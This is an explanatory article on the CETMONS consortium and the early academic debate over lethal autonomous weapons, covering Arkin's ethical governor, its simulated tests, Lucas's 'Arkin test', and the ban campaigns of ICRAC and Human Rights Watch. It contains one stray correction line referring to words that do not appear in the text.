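# CETMONS scholars in the early debate on autonomous weapons

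## What CETMONS was and who belonged to it

The Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS) was a network of American ethics centres, law scholars, engineers and military staff. It studied how new military technologies would affect war and the societies that build them. It began work around 2009, when academics were starting to seriously debate autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

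Several members became well known in that argument. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build legal limits into armed robots through software he called an ethical governor. George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, preferred flexible governance to an early ban. Their opponents were the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small group of academics who wanted a treaty, and later Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Arkin and Lucas mostly argued under their own names, so their views were not necessarily the consortium's.

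### Founding, purpose and money

Three ethics centres founded CETMONS: the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics at Arizona State, the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and the Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. Arizona State's press release of 15 October, *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009), introduced it as a new organisation. The Lincoln Center managed it, and Braden Allenby, a professor of engineering and ethics at Arizona State, chaired it. Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory, which Arkin directed, was already a partner. (The name wavers between "on" and "for" Emerging Technologies, sometimes within one document.)

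Allenby argued that the consortium was needed because nobody in government had this job. He said the armed forces thought about how a technology would help them fight and much less about what would happen when it reached civilian life. His example was insect-sized robots, which could spy and kill on the battlefield and threaten everyone's privacy at home. He also worried that a public backlash might stop the military from using a technology it needed. He made the same point in a statement in the programme of Tufts University's symposium *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012), where he counted backlash as a risk both to current missions and to long-term security. In these arguments Allenby leaned toward managing new weapons instead of stopping them, although he also warned that the same technologies could destabilise the nation-state and the military itself.

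*Correction: the words "I-beams and all" in the last sentence are a slip and should be deleted.*

CETMONS planned to divide its work among ten "thrust groups" on different subjects, so armed robots were one topic among many. One group covered international law, ethics and governance for robotics. Others covered non-lethal weapons, genetic technologies, the effect of new weapons on democracy, and "enhanced warfighters", which included research on keeping soldiers awake for longer and slowing their ageing. Each group would write its own grant proposals and develop scenarios and case studies. Allenby and Joel Garreau, a colleague at Arizona State, would then use the results to think about military operations and national security more broadly.

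No overall budget for the consortium seems to be public, and the plan left each group to find its own grants. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011), a press release from California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), reports one grant, from the Greenwall Foundation, for a study of military human enhancement. Pentagon staff took part in CETMONS, but this evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon funded it.

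The same release, dated 4 April 2011, announced that the Cal Poly group had become an institutional member. Its director, the philosopher Patrick Lin, joined the executive board, which was responsible for research, teaching, outreach and policy work. Lin had been an associate since 2009, when he was an ethics fellow at the Naval Academy. By 2011 the consortium also included researchers from Notre Dame, Rutgers, the Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Academy, along with senior staff from the arms manufacturer General Dynamics.

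### The robotics group

The clearest membership list is in a 2011 law-review article, *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. Marchant, Allenby and their colleagues signed it as the consortium's "Autonomous Robotics thrust group" and listed their positions at the time.

| Member | Position in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Gary Marchant | Professor of emerging technologies, law and ethics, Arizona State |
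| Braden Allenby | Professor of engineering and ethics, Arizona State; founding chair of CETMONS |
| Ronald Arkin | Professor of computing and director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory, Georgia Tech |
| Edward Barrett | Director of research, Stockdale Center, US Naval Academy |
| Jason Borenstein | Director of graduate research ethics programmes, Georgia Tech |
| Lyn Gaudet | Research director, Center for Law, Science & Innovation, Arizona State |
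| Orde Kittrie | Director of the law school's Washington programme, Arizona State |
| Patrick Lin | Assistant professor of philosophy, Cal Poly |
| George Lucas | Chair in ethics, US Naval Academy; professor, Naval Postgraduate School |
| Richard O'Meara | Retired US brigadier general; adjunct in global affairs, Rutgers |
| Jared Silberman | Navy lawyer for arms control and international law |

Four of the eleven worked at Arizona State and none at Case Western, although Case Western had helped found the consortium. Going by these positions, Arkin was the only one who built robots for a living.

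CETMONS had close ties to the military. Silberman advised the Navy's Office of Strategic Systems Programs, which looks after its submarine-launched nuclear missiles. O'Meara had been a fellow at the Stockdale Center, where Barrett and Lucas worked. Lucas also organised a three-day CETMONS workshop in Monterey for people from the armed forces, the Defense Department and universities. He told the Naval Postgraduate School that the aim was to address public anxiety about robotics and cyber warfare through careful reflection on law and morals. These ties show that the group worked alongside people who might one day have to use these weapons or give legal advice on them, but they don't show that the Navy dictated anyone's conclusions.

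### What became of the consortium

CETMONS was still active in September 2014. Its programme for a conference at Case Western opened with a session on autonomous robotic weapons, followed by sessions on cyber warfare, military genomics and non-lethal weapons (CETMONS, 2014). None of the eleven people who wrote the 2011 article was on a panel. The thrust groups met the next morning.

The known record of CETMONS's activity ends there. Civil Engineering (2022) introduced Allenby as the consortium's founding chair in an interview about conflict in cyberspace, but this does not show that the organisation still existed. No announcement of its closure is known. CETMONS may have dissolved, or its members may have stopped meeting.

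### The terms of the debate

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above includes the Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships at close range. The Phalanx can search for, evaluate and track a target, fire at it, and then check whether the target is destroyed. Marchant and his co-authors placed it among systems for which a human remains responsible but does not directly supervise each use of force. Their own term, "lethal autonomous robot", meant a robotic weapon able to use lethal force without human control or intervention.

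Autonomy can also be a setting on a machine. Aegis, the computer system that controls fire on some Navy ships, has four modes. In one, humans keep the decision to fire. In another, they set the priorities and Aegis determines how to carry them out. In a third, humans stay in the loop but the system can work without them, and in the last it does whatever it calculates is needed to save the ship. Marchant and colleagues also mention smart landmines and bombs that glide over a battlefield until they find a target. Anyone drafting a ban would have to decide which of these to include, and a ban on everything that fits the broad definition would include a gun already in service.

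International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction, which some writers call discrimination, requires fighters to direct attacks at combatants and military objects and never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. For a machine, distinction is largely a problem of recognizing whether a person is a soldier, a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender. Proportionality requires judging how much harm a particular military gain can justify, and there is no common unit for the two.

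Soft law means norms that guide behaviour without being legally enforceable. The standard example from science is the Asilomar guidelines on genetic engineering, which came out of a 1975 meeting of scientists and were widely followed by researchers around the world. A code of conduct for military robots would also be soft law, so it could be quick to write and easy to revise, but courts couldn't enforce it.

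The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a legally binding UN treaty from 1980 with more than 100 member states. Its rules on specific weapons are in separate protocols, so states can cover a new weapon without rewriting the whole treaty. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. This structure made the CCW a natural place for states to discuss autonomous weapons, which they began doing in 2014.

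### The 2008 Navy report

Before the camps formed, the field was so small that one page of acknowledgements could name much of it. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics*, one of the first dedicated studies of the subject, at Cal Poly with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Peter Asaro for his counsel and contributions, and Arkin, Lucas, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow for helpful discussions. Nine months later, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann. Arkin, Lucas and Lin joined CETMONS.

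CETMONS scholars saw a gap in official thinking about ethics. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Yet the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

They took their standard from Arkin: a robot should behave better than human soldiers, above all by committing fewer war crimes, but need not be morally perfect. In their conclusion, they lowered the standard to acting "at least as ethically" as human soldiers. They still called the challenges daunting, because nobody knew how to program a robot to tell combatants from civilians reliably.

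Their practical advice followed from that weakness. Until engineers solved the problem, the military could confine lethal robots to a "kill box", a marked-off area of the battlefield. It could build robots that attack only other machines or weapons, or arm robots only with non-lethal weapons until they proved reliable. It could also leave out any self-defence function, so that a robot in doubt could hold its fire. Lin and his co-authors also wanted rigorous testing, gradual introduction, more public disclosure where secrecy allowed, and clearer rules about who is responsible for an accident.

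They doubted that programming with fixed rules alone or machine learning alone would be enough. Rules fail in situations that programmers didn't foresee, and learning systems work best with one clear goal, which is rare on a battlefield. They suggested a hybrid of the two, built around the character traits of a good soldier. In the meantime, weapons could follow the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement in place of a fuller morality.

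Lin and colleagues rejected a moratorium on research because most of the dangers did not seem imminent enough to justify one, and they thought ethical study could run alongside development. They also thought that a country that banned the technology on its own would only handicap itself, though they expected the spread of such robots to require new treaties.

Sharkey had already objected to work of this kind on the grounds that defence organisations might point to the ethicists they were talking to and carry on as before. The authors replied that this would be easy to spot, and that funding for ethics research was one measure of an organisation's commitment. The funding argument is weak, because an organisation that wanted ethicists for cover would also have to pay for them. The authors conceded that exposure might come too late for the people harmed.

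### Main events, 2007–2017

- 2007: Arkin issues his technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior* at Georgia Tech.
- December 2008: Lin, Bekey and Abney complete their report for the Office of Naval Research.
- September 2009: Sharkey, Altmann, Sparrow and Asaro found ICRAC.
- October 2009: Arizona State announces the creation of CETMONS.
- September 2010: An ICRAC workshop in Berlin calls for international discussion of armed robots.
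- October 2010: A UN human-rights investigator urges states to address lethal robotics.
- April 2011: Cal Poly's ethics group joins CETMONS.
- 2011: The CETMONS robotics group publishes its joint article on governance.
- November 2012: Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
- November 2012: The US Defense Department issues its directive on autonomy in weapons.
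- April 2013: The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches in London.
- May 2014: CCW states hold their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
- September 2014: CETMONS holds its conference at Case Western.
- April 2015: CCW states hold a second informal meeting.
- April 2016: CCW states hold a third informal meeting.
- December 2016: CCW states agree to set up a formal group of governmental experts.
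- November 2017: The group of governmental experts meets for the first time.

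## Arkin's case for an ethical governor, and the replies

Arkin's argument begins with the fact that soldiers sometimes kill civilians and prisoners even when they have learned the rules. He thought it unrealistic to expect otherwise of people under the strain of war, and argued that a robot without fear, anger or a need to protect itself might commit fewer crimes. In 2008 he called this a research hypothesis: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, uses the line to promote it.

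By 2010, Arkin was more certain, writing in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that he was "convinced" robots could do better than human soldiers. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and ICRAC member, argued the opposite in the same volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

### Why a robot might behave better

Arkin's most important reason is that a commander can sacrifice a robot, so it can wait rather than shoot first at somebody who may turn out to be a civilian. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a soldier could. They would not act out of anger. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might discourage some of them.

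His remaining reason was "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But stress may not have been the only cause. According to a footnote in *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, 290 civilians died and the ship was using the Aegis combat system. Pentagon investigators thought stress might have played a significant part, but they also wanted further study of some of Aegis's design features.

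For evidence on soldiers' conduct, Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. If a comrade hurt or killed an innocent noncombatant, 55% of soldiers and only 40% of marines agreed that they would report it. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

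The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gave the same 10% figure when the Pentagon released the survey. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, a defence official said that troops with such thoughts "did not act on them". This is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people or property. She was partly right, though, because most of Arkin's figures are about attitudes. Arkin defined an atrocity as the killing of a noncombatant, but the findings he listed include no count of killings.

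He also cited a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped with the murder of noncombatants. These figures do not separate witnesses from participants. Arkin had good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but he had no comparable figures for robots.

### How the governor works

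Most popular rules for robots start with a ban on hurting people, which, as Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) observed, is no help with a robot whose job is to fight them. Arkin proposed software in which one part suggests an attack and another checks it. He called the checking part a governor, after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. He described the overall design in a 117-page technical report in 2007, and his laboratory later built a prototype of the governor with money from the Army Research Office.

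The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. In Arkin's notation, ρ is a response the robot might make, P is the set of all its possible responses, and P_l-unethical is the subset of unethical lethal responses. The governor must ensure that ρ ∉ P_l-unethical for every response the robot makes. If a proposed attack belongs to that subset, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot doesn't fire. It also alerts the operator and the planning software, which can look for another course of action.

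"Ethical" here means only consistent with the laws of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The software stores each rule as a constraint with a logical formula. For instance, the rule protecting cultural property blocks an attack when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes two-key permission. The orders for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

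An attack has to get through these checks in order:

1. A human has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot's certainty about what the target is, λ, reaches a threshold, τ, that humans set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. Every active prohibition in the set C_forbidden is false. A single true one stops the attack.
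4. At least one active obligation in the set C_obligate is true. If no order requires the attack, the robot holds its fire and carries on with its mission.
5. The software can find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected damage within a limit.

The fourth check makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody is obliged to make. But the obligations come from the mission's orders, so a commander who writes "Enemy convoys must be engaged", one of the prototype's constraints, removes most of the extra protection in attacks on convoys.

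For the proportionality check, humans rate each target's military necessity from 1 to 5. In the prototype, level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The software estimates casualties and damage to buildings for each possible release position, adds them into a figure that Arkin's team called "carnage", and picks the position with the lowest figure. The idea came from the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers should not intend harm to civilians and should also make a real effort to reduce it.

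The search begins with the most effective weapon and tries a less effective one only if the first weapon's best position exceeds the limit. As written, the procedure therefore finds the least harmful way to use the most effective acceptable weapon, even though the aircraft may be carrying a less harmful one.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone could attack only inside two marked kill zones, and its targets had a military necessity rating of 2. For the demonstration, the team set the software underneath the governor to attack every enemy it identified.

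In one scenario, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. The drone had identified them and they were inside a kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. One prohibition therefore applied, so the governor blocked the attack.

In the other, harder scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys created an obligation to attack it. The governor then searched for a place to drop a GBU-12. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because a level-2 target did not justify so much harm. It settled on a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

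In the prototype's figures, a GBU-12 bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the procedure did not go on to test it once the bomb had passed. A human commander could defend either choice, but the governor's choice depended on the order in which it searched.

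Both scenarios came out as the designers intended, so the logic worked on the cases they chose. But the team had made up the weapon figures and damage limits, and it gave the governor targets that the drone had already identified correctly. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption. The demonstration did not include enemies in disguise, faulty sensors, a real aircraft or a comparison with human pilots facing the same scenarios.

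In the conclusion of the 2007 report, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Schneier (2008) reproduced that conclusion in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin used the same words in the 2010 article, after the book and the prototype, and added that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed.

### Civilians, combatants and intentions

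Sharkey (2009) challenged the assumption about identification, arguing in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that robots could neither tell combatants from noncombatants nor ensure a proportionate response. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he accepted that sensors might detect a human being but thought they could reveal little else. He wrote that laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but that British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

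Arkin largely conceded the point about existing technology. He listed the ability to distinguish combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, and Human Rights Watch quoted the phrase against him. He answered that sensors would improve and that a robot could hold its fire when uncertain. The first claim was a forecast, and Sharkey's remarks about the sensors of 2012 were likely to become outdated. The second works only if the robot's certainty is a good guide to whether it is right, because the threshold τ, which stops a robot that is unsure of its target, does not stop one that is confident and wrong.

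Human Rights Watch gave an example of that kind of mistake. A frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A person would probably understand the scene, but a robot might register one person charging and two people with weapons. Better cameras would not necessarily help, because the robot would have to judge what these people mean to do. In many modern wars, fighters wear no uniform, and whether someone is a lawful target depends on their conduct.

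The organisation went further, drawing on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argued that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict other people's. That may be true, but a machine could learn to predict frightened behaviour from examples, without feeling fear. The toy-gun case is a serious practical problem for the governor, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever handle such cases.

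In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey also warned that automated weapons could extend the range of legally questionable targeted killings, as the use of drones already suggested. Better recognition would not address this worry. The governor offers limited protection against such killings, because the people ordering them would also write the robot's obligations.

### Who judges proportionality

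Human Rights Watch accepted that a computer could add up expected casualties but denied that this amounts to a proportionality judgment. Courts and armed forces ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided, and the Red Cross, in its commentary on the rule, calls the judgment a matter of "common sense and good faith". Human Rights Watch imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. The expected civilian harm may change as cars come and go or a school bus drives into view, and the leader's military value may also change from one moment to the next.

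In Arkin's design, people still set the necessity level and decide how much damage each level can justify, and the machine applies their judgment. That may be good enough for a fixed target in a quiet area. In the city, their judgment could be hours old by the time the aircraft acts on it, and a five-level scale is a crude way to record what a commander thinks a leader's death is worth.

Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported autonomous weapons, suggested a compromise. He would not use them against targets of opportunity, which turn up during a mission, but might use them against high-value targets, where the law allows more collateral damage. Human Rights Watch replied that he had not dealt with high-value targets who turn up unexpectedly. The objection was fair, and a commander would be most tempted to let the weapon fire in that case.

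### Whether compassion restrains soldiers

Arkin's argument about emotion focused on soldiers' anger and desire for revenge. Human Rights Watch agreed that it had "some merit" but said that compassion also stops soldiers from killing. It gave the example of a child pointing a gun. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a soldier who thought of his own children might hold fire and look for an alternative.

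Some of Arkin's own evidence supports his critics. He cited an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the 400 men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Arkin took this to show how hard it is to make people into fighters. Human Rights Watch quoted the writer Armin Krishnan, who regarded the same reluctance to kill as one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war.

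The governor could spare the child in some cases, because it doesn't need to defend the robot and would hold fire unless it was obligated to attack. But if the orders required the robot to engage anyone with a weapon, nothing in the design would make it hold fire. Human Rights Watch also feared that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying about mutiny. The two-key lock on the laws of war would do little to prevent this, since the dictator would presumably control both keys.

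### The survey that Arkin helped run

Half of Arkin's Army-funded project was the governor, and the other half was a study of what people would accept. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 usable responses to an online survey that closed in October 2007. Of these respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. Another 116 had none of these and stood in for the general public.

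More respondents accepted a human soldier than a robot under a soldier's control, and the fewest accepted an autonomous robot. The figures below are the percentages who found each acceptable in situations that involved taking human life, averaged across open warfare and covert operations.

| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 68 | 56 | 33 |
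| Robotics researchers | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Military | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Policymakers | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| General public | 64 | 49 | 25 |

51% of respondents accepted autonomous robots when the question asked about roles such as reconnaissance and guard duty and did not mention killing. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 69% thought robots would make it easier to start wars. Arkin could take some encouragement from the 59% who thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order.

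Human Rights Watch used the survey as evidence about public conscience. The Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, applies the "dictates of public conscience" to weapons even where no treaty covers them. The organisation quoted Arkin's own finding that more than half of the participants considered killing by autonomous robots unacceptable. The result is awkward for him because they objected even though he and Moshkina had asked them to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers.

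The survey's sample supports only weak conclusions, however. Human Rights Watch attributed this to its size, but Moshkina and Arkin were more worried about who took part. Participants had volunteered, often after seeing notices in robotics newsletters or articles in magazines such as *The Economist*. When the researchers emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, only 13 replied. Many who quit the survey did so when the questions turned to lethal force, apparently because the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the remaining respondents may have been more accepting of armed robots than those who quit.

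### Lucas and the Arkin test

Two other critics, Andreas Matthias and William Fleischman, questioned whether the governor was ethical at all. The design gives them grounds, because the governor checks an attack against laws and orders that other people have written and cannot judge whether those orders are good. Arkin was relaxed about which moral standards robots should follow. In 2012 Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote about holding robots to "moral standards, however defined", and they extended the subject to eldercare robots and robot nannies. The difficulty is plainer there, because a nanny has no equivalent of the laws of war for an engineer to encode.

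Lucas, Arkin's colleague in CETMONS, thought the word "ethical" was harmful. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) wrote that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He said machines needed to be safe and reliable, and their programming had to follow international law and the rules of engagement. He considered machine morality speculative and largely irrelevant to the systems of the time. He also criticized Human Rights Watch's report as "often poorly or incompletely informed" on technical details, although the report summarizes the governor accurately.

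Lucas turned Arkin's comparison of machines with soldiers into a standard, the "Arkin test". A machine passes if it obeys the relevant law and rules of engagement at least as reliably and consistently as humans do in similar circumstances. He likened it to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. If a machine also reduced the risk to troops and obeyed the law better than they did, Lucas thought using it would be morally required.

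The test would first require a measure of human performance. Lucas wanted numerical benchmarks, set in advance under the conditions in which the machine would operate. The Surgeon General's survey can't supply them, because it doesn't record how often soldiers misidentify the people they shoot at. The machine would then need many trials. If soldiers wrongly attacked a civilian in one encounter out of every 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without an error to be 95% confident that the machine's rate was no higher. They would also have to decide which soldiers to compare the machine with, since tired and angry troops are easier to outperform than rested ones.

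A machine could pass the test and still shoot the child with the gun, if the shooting was lawful. Lucas could accept that because he asked only for legal compliance, but Human Rights Watch could not, nor could anyone who expected the governor to supply the mercy that soldiers sometimes show.

Even a machine that passed would not be allowed to act alone, because another of Lucas's precepts forbids letting an unmanned system decide to attack without human oversight. Lucas credited that principle to ICRAC's Peter Asaro, though he got Asaro's first name wrong.

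## Governance first or a ban first: CETMONS members, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch

Lucas and Asaro agreed that a machine should not decide on its own to kill somebody, but disagreed about whether preventing this required a treaty. Asaro's organisation, ICRAC, had wanted one from the start. Lucas thought a ban would do harm. He claimed that the joint CETMONS article of 2011 had already argued for something looser, but the article is less opposed to treaties than he made it sound.

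### The joint article of 2011

Marchant and colleagues wanted governments to start discussing lethal autonomous robots before anyone deployed them. They took much of their technical background, with permission, from Arkin's 2009 book, including his reasons for thinking robots might behave better than soldiers. They also assumed that armies would eventually use such robots, an assumption their opponents disputed.

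The CETMONS group still presented the critics' arguments fairly. Sparrow had asked who would be responsible if an autonomous robot committed a war crime, and had found serious problems with blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine. He also doubted that machines would be able to judge proportionality reliably in the foreseeable future. Asaro feared that a country would try less hard to avoid war if it could send machines to fight. The article also mentioned Sharkey's doubts about whether machines could distinguish civilians from combatants. The group took no position on Sparrow's argument about responsibility, or on whether these robots differed enough from existing weapons to justify keeping them out of war.

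The group had its own worries about software. No single programmer understands all of a program with millions of lines, and a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun had already killed several South African soldiers. A civilian who forgot to program a robot to recognise a white flag might be legally liable for what the robot did. The group also borrowed a scenario from the writer P. W. Singer, in which a robot sentry shoots a bartender who mimics a gun with his hand to scare away a customer's hiccups.

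No treaty dealt specifically with military robots, and the group judged the existing arrangements "wholly inadequate to the task". It therefore set out possible restrictions that states had already accepted for other weapons.

| What a treaty could restrict | An existing example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to acquire biological weapons |
| Research and development | The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons, though few if any treaties ban all useful research |
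| Testing | A 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Deployment | A 2002 treaty required the US and Russia each to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 |
| Transfer | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to pass on their weapons |
| Use | The International Criminal Court's statute prohibits the use of poison and of bullets that expand in the body |

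The group thought states might add robots to the CCW, and suggested relying on the convention's principle against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. That seems the wrong principle, because it mainly protects soldiers from needlessly cruel wounds, and a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine decides to fire it. The convention's full title also covers weapons with "indiscriminate effects", which is much closer to Sharkey's worry.

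Marchant and his co-authors warned that treaties bind only states, which can refuse to join or later withdraw, and that terrorists might use such robots anyway. They added that limits based on a technology's intended use are very hard to verify without intrusive inspections, particularly for robots, because the same machine can carry cargo or a gun.

In the short term, they thought, formal treaties "may not be practicable", so they also described several softer options:

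- Drafting a code of conduct gets people talking. But three groups had recently proposed competing codes for synthetic biology, and it was unclear who had the authority to make one stick.
- Officials from different governments could meet regularly. In the Australia Group, 41 countries voluntarily coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.
- Countries could build confidence by sharing technical information or by agreeing to a limited moratorium on deployment.
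- States could sign a framework convention that asks little of them at first and add stronger rules later, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

The group declined to choose among these measures and said that governments could combine them. But it wanted quick action and cited a dilemma described by David Collingridge. Before people use a technology, they know too little about its risks to justify limits, and once it is established, it is often too late to impose them.

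### ICRAC and the Berlin statement

The CETMONS group described ICRAC as small and said its campaign lacked the momentum to produce new law. The group also thought the wisdom of a treaty was "far from clear". But it did not dismiss ICRAC, pointing out that a non-governmental campaign had led the way to the ban on landmines.

In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), issued in Sheffield, the four founders called for urgent discussion of arms control for military robots. They proposed banning armed autonomous systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also wanted to ban robot weapons in space and nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, and to limit the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems.

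Much of this concerned the stability of peace as well as the conduct of soldiers. Even a flawless ethical governor would not help stop an arms race or make leaders more reluctant to start a war, and Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers omits these dangers.

ICRAC developed its proposals at a workshop in Berlin. A majority of the participants wanted a treaty to prohibit the development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous robot weapons. For remote-controlled weapons, they proposed limits on numbers, range, payload and endurance, and restrictions on very small armed machines. They allowed for exceptions where automation was already customary or where there was a compelling case for using it to protect people from immediate threats. The Phalanx would probably have qualified for an exception. They rejected any exception for robots that needed autonomy to defend themselves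 or defeat an opponent.

ICRAC lists 21 individual endorsers of the statement and acknowledges that participants disagreed about the details of the text, the ethics and the political strategy. Some could not vote or endorse the statement because of the institutions they worked for.

ICRAC dates the endorsement to October 2010, but *Arms Control for Robots*, a project page from the German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, dates the workshop to 20–22 September. The statement was public by 25 September, when the blog post *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) reproduced part of it. Perhaps ICRAC finished collecting individual endorsements in October.

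At least one CETMONS member, Arkin, almost certainly attended the workshop. Wallach and Allen (2010), who both signed the statement, listed him on their blog among the expected participants, and a post after the workshop mentioned conversations with him in Berlin the previous week. Neither Arkin nor any of his ten co-authors on the CETMONS article is among the endorsers. That doesn't show that he voted against the statement, since he may have abstained or been unable to vote.

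### Human Rights Watch and the Campaign

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which gave the idea of a ban the backing of a large organisation. It asked states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in national law, and to review relevant technologies from the earliest stages of development. The ban would cover weapons that choose to use lethal force without human input, and those whose human supervision is too weak to matter, such as a swarm of dozens of aircraft under one operator. *Losing Humanity* left the exact boundary for further study.

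The ban advocates' argument about accountability was stronger than their predictions about technology, because better sensors would not solve the problem it raised. A commander may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and a programmer who makes an honest mistake has not committed a war crime. Victims could in theory sue the manufacturer, but many would be poor and displaced, and they would have to bring the case in a foreign country against a company that had warned its military customers about the risks.

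Human Rights Watch wanted soft law as well as a ban. It asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct, citing the CETMONS article for examples from other fields.

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly on 23 April 2013. The day before the launch, about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London to plan their work. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham 2013) records their discussions. Its list of participants includes none of the eleven people who wrote the CETMONS article.

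Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, told the conference that killer robots were inevitable only "if we sit back and do nothing". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch expected the moral argument to matter most, because people reacted with disbelief to the idea of a machine deciding whom to kill. He also warned that countries in an arms race would not wait for good artificial intelligence and might add crude software to weapons they already had.

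### Lucas's attack on the ban

Lucas called proposals for a ban "premature, ill timed, and ill informed". He argued that countries with little respect for international law would ignore a ban, which would weaken respect for law in general. He also thought a ban would hold back useful robots, such as those that help after natural disasters, and that existing law could punish people who recklessly built or used unmanned weapons.

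His point about disaster robots was unfair to Human Rights Watch, which had asked for a ban on weapons and said it did not want to block all work in robotics. A badly drafted treaty could still cause the problem he described, because rescue robots and weapons share much of their technology.

To support his claim about existing law, Lucas cited the 2011 article he had co-written. The pages he cited mostly list possible arms-control restrictions. Elsewhere in the article, he and his co-authors discussed existing rules on command responsibility and the prosecution of war crimes, but concluded that these and related principles alone were unlikely to control the robots adequately.

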